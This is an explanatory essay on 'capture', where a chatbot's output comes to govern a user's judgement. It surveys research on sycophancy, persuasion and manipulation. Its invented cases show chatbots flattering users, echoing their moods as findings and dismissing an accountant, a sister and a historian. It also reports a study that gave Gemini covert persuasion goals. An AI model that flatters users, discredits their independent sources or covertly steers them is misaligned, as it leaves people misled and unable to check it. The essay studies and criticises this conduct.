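# Capture by an AI System: When a Person's Judgement Is Taken Over by What They Consult

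## What it means to be captured by an AI system

People now consult chatbots about personal decisions as well as questions of fact. One risk is capture, in which the system's answers come to determine what a person concludes, the person loses any independent way to check whether those answers are good, and the conclusions still feel like their own. The literature on AI has no settled definition of capture, so this working definition combines ideas from several authors.

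In an invented example, a woman owns half of a small catering firm and cannot decide whether to leave it. Her business partner makes decisions without her, but they built the firm together and she would lose money by going. Every evening for two months she types the day's events into a chatbot and asks what she should make of them. The replies are patient and articulate, and from them she picks up the phrase "a pattern of exclusion" for what used to be a list of annoyances. In the fifth week her accountant tells her that the partner has been covering the firm's shortfalls out of his own pocket. She pastes the accountant's email into the chat, and the chatbot replies that accountants look after the books and not the people. When her sister urges her over the phone to wait, she describes that call too, and the chatbot replies that her sister has always avoided conflict. At the end of the two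 months she decides to leave. When a friend asks how she reached the decision, she says she finally thought it through.

She meets all three conditions for capture:

1. Her conclusions follow the system's output. Had the replies leaned towards staying, she would have leaned that way too.
2. She runs the checks that could correct the output through the system itself, or discounts them on its word. The accountant and the sister were independent checks, since what they told her did not depend on the chatbot. Each stopped counting once she had asked the chatbot about them.
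3. She takes the result for her own judgement.

Any one of these conditions without the others is fairly ordinary. A woman who tells her friends "I'm leaving because the chatbot said I should" meets the first condition but not the third, and her friends know what to argue with. If she had taken the partnership agreement to a solicitor and let the solicitor's reading count against the chatbot's, she would not meet the second, however many evenings she spent typing to the chatbot. Capture also comes in degrees and affects some subjects but not others, so the same woman might still decide quite independently where to send her son to school.

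### The nearest published ideas

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes cognitive surrender. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. Shaw and Nave add a third system outside the head, the AI. A person surrenders by adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding the other two systems. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum but stays in charge of the problem. The user who surrenders "adopts the AI's judgment as their own", which is close to the first and third conditions. Surrender doesn't require the second, because a person can surrender on one question and check the next. Shaw and Nave also allow that a surprising answer from the AI sometimes makes people think harder.

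"Epistemic capture" is an older phrase, and when it was first applied to AI it described whole societies. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, worried that as AI systems come to organise journalism, content moderation and polling, public knowledge would increasingly become a by-product of the systems' output. People writing online about so-called AI psychosis have since applied the phrase to individuals who hold down jobs and talk normally but have lost much of their ability to revise some set of beliefs when evidence goes against it. The second condition is meant to describe that loss.

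Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. Their argument starts with the move from search engines to chatbots. A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer that hides any disagreement among the sources, so the user can skip the comparison. People also tend to take fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker knows the subject. That is a serviceable rule of thumb among humans, but a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) writes fluently and confidently whether or not what it writes is well founded. The user comes away feeling that they know something without having judged it.

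Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated recommendations. To over-trust a source, they argue, is to misjudge something that could in principle deserve trust, and a language model has no internal machinery for holding or revising beliefs at all. Many researchers would dispute that claim about language models. But the description of the user doesn't depend on it, because the woman with the catering firm could skip the work of judging just as easily if the chatbot reasoned superbly. The more important difference between epistemia and capture is that epistemia describes an arrangement, which arises wherever people substitute generated text for evaluation, while capture is a fact about a particular person. Someone can use the same chatbot every day and avoid capture by continuing to consult one good accountant.

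Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that epistemia "does not depend on error rates" and persists when the answers are accurate. The same is true of capture, because none of the three conditions requires the woman to be wrong. Perhaps her partner is a bully and she should have left a year ago, but if the opposite were true, she would have no way of finding out.

Sceptics are right, up to a point, that following a reliable system is a good policy. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. But this means the user benefits only if the system is right, on questions where they can no longer tell whether it is. There is also a practical reason not to include falsity in the definition of capture. A decision such as whether to leave a business partnership has no answer key, so a definition that required a proven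 mistake could hardly ever apply to it.

### Where the word comes from

The term "capture" comes from the study of government. In regulatory capture, an idea associated with the economist George Stigler, an agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to police. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) quotes a strict definition from the volume in which it appears, which requires that this happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Kwak, a law professor, thought this definition was incomplete. In the years before the financial crisis that began in 2007, American agencies relaxed one rule after another in the banks' favour, and self-interest did not seem to explain all of it. Many of the regulators apparently believed that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak cites the economist Willem Buiter, who in 2008 wrote of "cognitive regulatory capture", in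 which officials absorb the industry's aims and its perception of reality "as if by osmosis".

Kwak's term is cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, regard as higher in status, or know socially. In one of his anecdotes, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial firm in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, an employee of the firm's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

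Nobody bribed that employee, who may have been sincere. This sense of "capture" carries over to chatbots, and the literature on regulators includes a version of the second condition. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture partly by the marginalising of alternative viewpoints. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on agencies that act in good faith but depend on the firms they regulate for information and cannot review it sceptically.

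The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen applied the word "capture", already used of institutions, to individuals. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) starts with a couple on a long European holiday who would not go to the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbits. In his definition, value capture happens to a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present an explicit and usually simplified version of some value, such as a step count or a law school ranking, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that area of life.

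Nguyen counts voluntary cases as capture, since people buy Fitbits in order to be pushed. He excludes anyone who uses the metric under reflective control. A person who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether their body feels better and drops the device if it doesn't, is using a proxy but has not been captured. Nguyen also describes a subtler variety, application capture, in which a person still professes the old values but uses the metric to judge what satisfies them. For example, an academic says she cares about understanding but judges each of her papers by its citations. The woman in the partnership could be in a similar position. She still says she values loyalty, as she always has, but she now relies on the chatbot's replies to determine what counts as disloyal.

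The analogy is imperfect because Nguyen's captured people adopt a ready-made standard without changing it, whereas a chatbot fits its answers to the person typing. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, treats this difference as a reason for more concern. He describes a "linguistic value capture" that needs no crude metric, because a system that adapts to its users can influence their practical reasoning through the words they use to work out what they want. Monti mainly fears that governments and companies will steer a public's moral vocabulary this way. He argues that this could happen but gives no data on how often it does.

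### Why a chatbot tends to agree

Nobody at the company that built the chatbot wanted this woman to leave her firm. If the chatbot's replies still favour what she is already inclined to do, evening after evening, the most likely reason is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

The usual explanation is how developers train these systems. They first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then tune it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. In a third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the better of two answers, over many pairs. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

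People like to hear that they are right. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who examined a set of answer comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs. Suppose that raters, shown two equally accurate answers, pick the more agreeable one 55 times in 100. A reward model trained on their choices will score agreement slightly higher, and training an AI system to earn higher scores can turn that slight preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the reward model as having internalised an "agreement is good" heuristic.

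*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models and found that in 48% of cases the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The woman's business partner, typing his own account into the same chatbot, might well be reading that he is the one who has been wronged.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on human raters. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy at every major training checkpoint of three open models, and concluded that preference training is "likely not the primary cause", because the tendency was typically well established by the end of the first two stages. Earlier results conflict. One group found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's models failed.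 Human raters could still contribute, since preference training, the third stage, could amplify a tendency formed in the first two. Three open models also provide limited evidence about the commercial chatbots most people use.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no quantity of preference data could remove the problem, because a choice between two answers cannot show whether the chosen one was better or only more agreeable. That may be right, but developers can still change how severe the problem is. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable.

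Evidence that a system is sycophantic is not yet evidence that it captures its users, because sycophancy is a property of the system and capture is a condition of the person. A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still capture a user who stopped checking it. Even if the woman's chatbot is perfectly sycophantic, her conclusions seem to follow its output, which is the first condition, although the output arguably follows her if it only echoes her. She began undecided, and the chatbot presented one of her several moods as a finding, with reasons. She would probably have reached a different conclusion if it had presented another. The case is less clear for a user who arrives with their mind made up.

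### What could count as evidence

Conceptual argument can define capture and distinguish it from persuasion or ordinary trust, but it cannot establish whether capture happens or how often. Mathematical models can help show whether it is possible. In these models, an idealised user weighs evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes while talking to a chatbot biased towards agreement, and the user's resulting beliefs are calculated. If even this user can end up with false beliefs, carelessness is not the whole explanation, although the result depends on how realistic the assumptions about the user and the chatbot are.

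Experiments can establish cause and effect because researchers randomly assign which chatbot people use, or whether its answers are right. But experiments are usually short, and the woman took five weeks to start checking her accountant's advice with the chatbot. Records of real conversations and case reports cover weeks and months, but they come disproportionately from people for whom something went badly wrong, and they rarely show what the same person would have believed without the chatbot.

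Kwak met that last difficulty with regulators, and conceded that cultural capture is nearly impossible to prove in a given case, because there are always several explanations of why someone holds a belief. Researchers who study chatbots have one advantage over him, because the conversation leaves a written log. But the log holds only what the user typed. If the woman rang her accountant back and gave weight to his answer, the log would not show it.

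## How capture differs from persuasion

Persuasion changes a belief and leaves the person's means of assessing beliefs in place. Capture changes what does the assessing.

Suppose the woman with the catering firm had used the chatbot only once. She asks whether her partner may sign contracts without her, and it replies that many partnership agreements require both owners' signatures. She finds the clause in her own agreement, counts two contracts that broke it, and decides to leave. A week later her accountant tells her that the partner has been covering the firm's shortfalls, and she reconsiders. The chatbot persuaded her but did not capture her, because the accountant's news could still influence her without her consulting the chatbot first.

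McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids*, borrows a definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person rationally persuades another when the persuader only gives reasons, the listener changes their mind because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. Chatbots may have no intentions, so McKenna assigns the intention to the people who supply the technology. The comparison with capture doesn't need anyone's intention, because capture can happen when nobody intends it.

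Writers disagree about whether taking someone's word counts as persuasion. McKenna imagines a person so deferential to a political commentator that they adopt the commentator's view on taxes as soon as they learn it. He calls this influence but not persuasion, because persuasion would require the person to have read the commentator's case. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* recognises "persuasion via trust", in which someone believes a claim because another person uttered it. McKenna's usage is more convenient here, because the contrast with capture depends on whether the person weighs anything. But the choice of words matters less than it seems, since even someone who takes the commentator's word on taxes might not take it on the commentator's own reliability.

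### Four differences

The most basic difference is that persuasion changes what a person believes, while capture takes over how they judge evidence. After the single evening with the partnership agreement, the woman has a new belief about her partner, but she would still treat money out of his own pocket as a sign of good faith. After two months of nightly conversations, she has to ask the AI system what the money is a sign of. When the accountant's email arrives, she doesn't form an opinion of it until the system replies.

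Capture is also wider in scope than persuasion. An argument about unsigned contracts has no bearing on which chef the woman should hire or whether her sister is being fair. A person who has handed her judgement over to a system is exposed on every question she brings to it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, describes millions of people using these systems as companions, thought partners and guides to the world around them. Such broad use is not itself capture, but it determines how far capture could reach. One bad argument gives the woman one false belief, but if she relies on a chatbot for everything and it habitually interprets silence as hostility, she will be wrong about her partner, her sister and her son's teacher in the same direction, and the three mistakes will seem to confirm one another.

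A persuaded person also responds to how good the reasons are. She left because of a clause she had read, and she would have stayed without it. A captured person responds to the fact that the system has given reasons. This difference is the easiest of the four to test.

The last difference is whether she can restate and defend her conclusion without the system. McKenna quotes John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill thought that someone who cannot answer the other side has no grounds for preferring either, and ends up following authority or inclination. That is a demanding standard, as McKenna says, and many people who came to a belief sensibly would fail it because they have since forgotten their reasons. A captured person, on the other hand, may be very fluent. The woman can say "a pattern of exclusion"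 and list six incidents in order, because she has rehearsed them every evening. Restating is therefore weak evidence either way. A better test is to give her an objection that she hasn't yet typed into the chat, and see whether she tries to answer it or reaches for her phone.

### Swapping in a bad argument

A captured person would have followed even a bad argument for the opposite view, which a persuaded person would have rejected. For example, the chatbot could have told the woman on the decisive evening to stay because partnerships that survive nine years never fail. She knows a couple whose restaurant closed in its twelfth year. If the chatbot had only ever persuaded her, she would have thought of that couple and rejected the argument. If it had captured her, she would have stayed in the firm and repeated the chatbot's reasoning to her friends.

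"Bad" has to mean bad in a way she could have detected herself. If the chatbot had invented a clause in the agreement and she couldn't get hold of the document, she might have reasoned well from a false premise. This possibility makes trials of AI persuasion hard to interpret. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed was as effective at raising belief in a conspiracy theory, when told to argue for it, as at lowering belief when told to argue against it. So what persuaded people was not a reliable guide to the truth. This doesn't show that they had stopped weighing what they read, since they may have had no way to check it.

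Some evidence suggests that people in such conversations do weigh what they are told. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that a chatbot talked people out of unfounded beliefs just as well when the researchers presented it as an expert, implicitly a human one. The effect seems to come from the facts and evidence in the conversation rather than any special attitude to AI, which would make it persuasion and not deference. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, finds this encouraging, because people who change their minds in response to evidence and argument are behaving rationally. That seems fair for a single conversation, but it leaves open how the same people would respond after fifty.

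An invented example puts the test into numbers. A chatbot answers ten questions for each of three people. Five of the answers are right, and five are wrong in ways that an attentive person could spot.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 | 80 percentage points |
| Ben | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 | 0 points |
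| Cora | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 | 0 points |

Ana and Cora accept the same number of answers, so you can't distinguish them by the total. Ana's acceptance depends on whether the answer is right, while Cora might as well be tossing a coin. Ben accepts every answer, right or wrong, and he is the one who resembles a captured person. The pattern to look for is a high acceptance rate that is the same, or nearly the same, for right and wrong answers.

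The total also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Suppose it gets nine answers out of ten right and everyone keeps the same habits. Ana now accepts 9.2 answers on average (all nine right ones, and the wrong one a fifth of the time) and Ben accepts ten, so anyone who looked only at the totals would think they were equally careful. With a very accurate system, Ben's habit stays hidden until he accepts an error that matters. Researchers who want to measure discrimination therefore have to plant errors, as Shaw and Nave did when they varied whether the assistant's answers were right. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that accuracy may also make the habit worse. In what they call the "accuracy paradox", the closer a system comes to sounding like a factual authority, the more it risks encouraging blind trust and weakening the checks on it.

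A score of zero can still mislead. If the ten questions were about Portuguese inheritance law, Ben may have accepted every answer because he didn't know enough to judge them. A fair test would show him similar wrong answers without telling him where they came from. If he catches four out of five on a plain sheet of paper but none from the chatbot, the source is overriding a judgement he is able to make.

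Even then, the test covers only the first condition for capture, that the person's conclusions follow the system's output. Ben may admit that he goes along with whatever the chatbot says, in which case he does not mistake the results for his own judgement. He may also plan to ring a lawyer after the experiment, so an independent check is still to come. Ana's good score could hide her dependence on the chatbot. Perhaps she asked it "Are you sure?" after every answer and it withdrew four of the five wrong ones, so that every check she made relied on the system.

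For a decision like the woman's, which has no agreed right answer, researchers could instead vary the quality of the arguments and see whether she notices a gap in the reasoning. This measurement is less precise, because people disagree about what counts as a gap.

### Education, conversion and charismatic people

If capture means a change in how someone assesses beliefs, then a statistics course looks like capture. A student arrives trusting anecdotes, and two years later she asks how large the sample was. Her teachers have deliberately changed her standards, and she couldn't have judged in advance whether the new ones were better.

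Education also changes a person's standards, but a student can go on to use her new standards against the people who taught her. A student who has learned what a confounding variable is can find one in her lecturer's own research. Similarly, if the chatbot had taught the woman in the catering firm to read the firm's accounts, she would have been better able to catch the chatbot's mistakes. So a person is captured only if her standards have changed and she has also lost the ability to apply them without the source. This distinction works well for a good course near its end, but less well for a first-year student, who takes nearly everything on trust, or for a school that punishes questions. Those are borderline cases of capture, and a definition should allow for them.

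Religious conversion is a harder case, because a convert may adopt an authority that also rules on which objections count. Someone who comes to believe that doubts are temptations has a reason to dismiss the next doubt. But many converts join a tradition whose interpreters have disagreed for centuries and whose texts any member can quote against the clergy, and they still have relatives outside it who will speak frankly to them. A convert with those checks has new beliefs and standards but has not been captured. A convert whose group settles every question and teaches that outsiders' criticisms are worthless does meet the second condition. Whether that person meets the third depends on how they hold the belief, since someone who says "I accept this because the church teaches it" is deferring openly.

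An obvious objection to both replies is that nobody assesses anything from scratch. *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement* describes a sceptic who accepts no premise on the speaker's word and believes nothing in the area under discussion without an argument for it. To persuade her of a conclusion, the speaker needs a premise, then an argument for the premise, then an argument for whatever that rests on, with no natural end. Ordinary persuasion therefore relies on some things that the listener already believes or takes on trust. So independence cannot require the woman to check everything. She needs only some check, on the matters she cares about, whose result the chatbot does not determine.

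### When persuasion repeats

Suppose the chatbot gives the woman a decent argument on each of forty evenings, and she accepts each one because it is decent. No single evening looks like capture, but she may still be captured by the end. This could happen in at least two ways.

One way persuasion can lead to capture is by building trust. After thirty sound answers, it is reasonable to check the thirty-first less carefully, just as people stop counting their change in a shop that has never cheated them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) makes a similar prediction on a larger scale, that as people talk to these systems more often, they may come to trust them, seek their advice and defer to them. Having been persuaded by earlier answers would then give people a reason to accept later ones without being persuaded.

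The other way is through the beliefs themselves. Once the woman believes that her partner is scheming, his covering the shortfalls looks like part of the scheme. She now judges new facts by her earlier conclusions. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes subtle changes of conviction and salience in chatbot users that fall short of delusion but can still have lasting effects on how a person sees the world. It supposes these changes are more common than delusions, though it notes that nobody has done the epidemiological studies needed to say how common even the delusions are.

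This second route is a problem for the distinction, because a belief and a means of assessing beliefs are often the same thing at different moments, so there is no sharp line between changing one and changing the other. The best available reply is to compare the woman with herself. One could give her the argument about nine-year partnerships in the first week and again in the eighth, or tell her about the shortfalls on an evening when the chatbot is down. If she could once have rejected the argument and no longer can, something other than her opinion of her partner has changed. There will be no particular evening on which it changed, but the distinction can still be useful, just as the word "bald" is useful even though there is no particular hair whose loss makes a man bald.

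Capture does not require a machine either. A mentor, a guru or a controlling husband can come to decide what someone concludes, explain away every friend's objections, and leave the person convinced that they have finally started thinking for themselves. Such cases meet all three conditions, and Kwak's regulators were also captured without AI. If AI systems deserve separate attention, it must be because they have particular features that make capture more likely or harder to undo.

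### When a persuasive argument stops being evidence

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (Deller 2026, in *Philosophy & Technology*) argues that persuasion can itself be harmful, whether or not it turns into something else. The paper starts from the claims that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes and that it may well not become reliably truthful. If both are right, people lose much of their justification for beliefs they form through argument.

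*Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (McKenna 2026), a reply to it, sets out the steps. Developers can train a system to persuade because people can tell when something has persuaded them. Training it to be truthful is harder, because on many questions people don't know which answers are true. The resulting systems will produce persuasive arguments for any conclusion, including many arguments that Deller calls infelicitous, meaning that the conclusion is false or the reasons don't support it. At present, an argument's persuading a careful listener is some evidence that it is a good one. It will stop being evidence once there are enough persuasive bad arguments.

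Philosophers call this kind of loss an undercutting defeater. *Defeater Goes External* calls it "undermining" and explains it with an example about swans. If you believe that all swans are white and then see a black one, you have evidence that your belief is false. If you learn instead that the white bird you saw last week wasn't a swan, you lose some of the support for your belief but gain no evidence against it. Deller's claim is of the second kind. The arguments that convinced you may have led you to a true belief, but you still wouldn't know that it was true.

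This goes further than the old sceptical point that any argument might be wrong. Deller compares it to testing diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat, and the test worked until the 1990s, when manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, a stone that also passes it. Jewellers had reason to distrust the test only once the market was full of fakes, not merely because a fake was possible.

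McKenna accepts the conclusion but thinks that the diamonds point to a different cause. Moissanite only had to pass the test and be plentiful. In the same way, AI systems would only need to match good human arguers and write vastly more. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 persuasive arguments about a set of yes-or-no questions, and 80 favour the true answer. Someone persuaded by one of them at random has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If AI systems then add 900 arguments, no more persuasive than the others and divided evenly between yes and no because people on both sides have commissioned them, 530 of the 1,000 arguments favour the truth, and the chance of being right falls to 53 per cent.

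This version doesn't depend on a forecast, and it is easier to defend against the objection that people are naturally vigilant about what others tell them. Deller replies to that objection that vigilance either lets persuasive bad arguments through or is so strict that it keeps out good ones too. McKenna suggests that vigilance could work normally and still be overwhelmed by volume. He also points out that intellectuals have always produced persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions, so many of those arguments must be bad, yet few people conclude that nobody can learn anything from intellectuals. He suggests that everyone has been protected because humans need time and effort to make arguments.

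Recent evidence partly supports each of them. *Believe Me*, a newsletter piece on a trial that pitted AI systems against human persuaders, reports that the systems comfortably beat even elite debaters, which makes Deller's forecast look less risky than McKenna supposes. But the humans caught up when the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, so some of the advantage came from producing more text. (Writing more in one conversation is not quite the same as flooding a whole society with arguments.) An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain notes that the techniques that most increase persuasiveness also reduce factual accuracy.

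Both versions seem to overstate how much warrant is at risk. The contaminated market matters much less to a jeweller who knows the mine than to one who buys stones from strangers. Once the woman had read the clause in her partnership agreement, her belief rested on the clause, so it doesn't matter how many persuasive and misleading things chatbots have written about partnership agreements in general. The argument is strongest where there is no clause to look up, as in much of ethics and politics, or in deciding whether nine years of friendship outweigh two broken promises.

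Losing warrant in this way is a harm of persuasion, but it is not yet capture. It can happen to someone who still judges entirely for herself, reading each argument closely and talking it over with her sister, because the world has made her usual methods less reliable. Whether it becomes a step towards capture depends on what she does when she realises this. She might stop listening to arguments, which would protect her from the bad ones but also keep her from learning from the good ones. She might rely more on evidence that no argument can alter, such as the firm's bank statements. Or, faced with more arguments than she could ever read, she might ask the chatbot which of them are any good. This is the most convenient option, especially as the number of arguments grows. But it gives the chatbot the job she was afraid of doing badly, and from then on she will consider an argument against the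 chatbot's advice only if the chatbot recommends it.

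## How capture differs from manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misusing a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. On several of their accounts, nothing manipulated the woman with the catering firm, though many people who heard about her would say the chatbot did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces the problem with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do something other than what she has planned. Reasons haven't persuaded her, so he might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the benefits, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Any of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

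### Four accounts of manipulation

One answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. For example, if a cinema could sell more drinks by flashing "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, the audience would buy them without having deliberated about it. (Subliminal advertising probably doesn't work this well.) Taken literally, this account excludes everything on Irving's list, because Tonya deliberates throughout. A looser version, on which any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, is too broad, because it includes wearing a suit to an interview.

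The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago clearly manipulates Othello in this sense, by filling him with false beliefs and groundless suspicions. Nagging is harder to fit into this account, since a teenager who keeps asking for a new phone hasn't tricked anyone. Some philosophers therefore count pressure short of coercion as manipulation too.

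Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might say that 90 per cent of patients survive it, rather than that 10 per cent die, and the patient may never notice that the wording influenced the decision.

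Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that influence can be manipulative in full view. He imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly what the marketers are doing and why, but she starts to doubt her decision anyway. Klenk also points out that the view that manipulation must be hidden has an odd consequence. It implies that a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through the appeal, even though the salesman did just what he would have done to a more gullible customer.

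Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method shows the person any reasons they may have for it. A salesman may sincerely believe that a car would suit a buyer, but he still manipulates the buyer if he would have appealed to the buyer's pride whether or not this showed them why the car would suit them. Klenk accepts that many parents of small children are manipulators on this view, and he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He later renamed the view "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" had made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are cunning.

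If chatbots have no intentions, they could count as manipulators on only some of these accounts. The simplest version of bypassing reason requires no intention, since the flashed message would work no matter who or what put it there, though several recent refinements require the influencer to act intentionally. Hidden influence doesn't obviously require intention either. Klenk notes that the definition leaves room for unintended manipulation, which he considers a mistake. On Noggle's account, a chatbot without intentions can't manipulate, because trickery is something an agent attempts. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, also reports that for Noggle the manipulator influences someone's attitudes intentionally.

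Klenk's account is the hardest to apply. It requires a manipulator to disregard a user's reasons, which a system that cares about nothing does, but also to aim at something. Klenk leaves open whether software designed to keep people engaged could itself be a manipulator. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests a weaker requirement, that the influence be non-accidental. A chatbot whose training rewarded agreement meets this requirement even if it intends nothing.

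### How AI researchers draw the line

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which gives people honest and rational arguments "so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs". Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. Capture makes this harder, because the woman endorses her conclusion wholeheartedly and would be offended if anyone called it the chatbot's. The distinction depends on whether her endorsement is authentic, and asking her won't settle that.

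In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use a stricter definition of manipulation, which requires the influencer to "deliberately" circumvent or degrade a person's capacity to reason. They avoid the question of whether a model can do anything deliberately by giving it a covert goal in its instructions.

The nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while the model covertly argued for one side. In one version, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics. In the other, it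 had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

The following percentages, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published, are for people who switched from the opposite side to the one they had heard argued for.

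| Subject | Read cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate made no reliable difference. The manipulative version did better than the other two only on health. The instructions still clearly changed how the chatbot behaved. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, against 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. These rates are somewhat uncertain because another AI model identified the tactics. That model did well on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

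More manipulation therefore did not mean much more influence, and some of the tactics may have backfired. Participants tended to move less towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it cast doubt on what other people and institutions had told them. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested, so they are weak evidence about what each tactic does. The second result is still relevant to capture, because discounting other sources on the system's word is part of the second condition for it.

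The study was not designed to detect capture and could not have done so. Someone who moves from 40 to 75 after one conversation might move back the next day after talking to her sister. In the policy studies, the researchers also forbade participants to leave the browser window so that nobody could look up the fictitious charities. This was sensible for the experiment, but it removed the independent checks that a captured person would have stopped using on her own.

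### An act and a condition

Manipulation is something one party does to another, while capture is a condition a person ends up in. A person can be captured without anyone having manipulated them, and many people who are manipulated are not captured. Klenk makes part of this point when he says that his account explains what makes an act manipulative, and that a full theory would also have to explain what happens to the target.

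In an invented case of manipulation without capture, a salesman falsely tells the woman from the catering firm that the price of an oven will rise at midnight and that her competitors have all bought one. She buys it. The next morning she sees the same price on the company's website, rings two competitors who have never heard of the oven, and sends it back. The salesman tricked her, hid what he was doing and didn't care whether she saw any real reason to buy. But he hadn't captured her, because she found him out by using her own judgement and sources he didn't control.

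Capture can also happen without a manipulator. A retired surveyor notices that the distances between old churches in his county are often multiples of 1.7 kilometres, and he asks a chatbot whether this means anything. It replies that he may have found a lost unit of measurement and suggests that he try wells and crossroads. If it had replied that some number was bound to keep turning up among so many sites, he would have dropped the idea. After three months he has a sixty-page manuscript. When a historian tells him that half of the churches were rebuilt on new sites, he tells the chatbot, which replies that specialists often miss patterns outside their own field. He tells his daughter that he worked the theory out himself.

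The surveyor meets all three conditions for capture, but nobody wanted him to believe in the lost unit. He reasoned hard throughout, so nothing bypassed his reason in the way a subliminal message would. Only the hidden-influence account could plausibly classify the case as manipulation, because he didn't know how strongly the replies leaned towards agreement. Some AI researchers would accept that classification. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, but allow that it may emerge from opaque processes without any malicious instruction. Researchers can use the word this way, but it then covers both a salesman's lie and a side effect of training. These need different remedies, since the ban on lying to customers that would have stopped the salesman would not have helped the surveyor.

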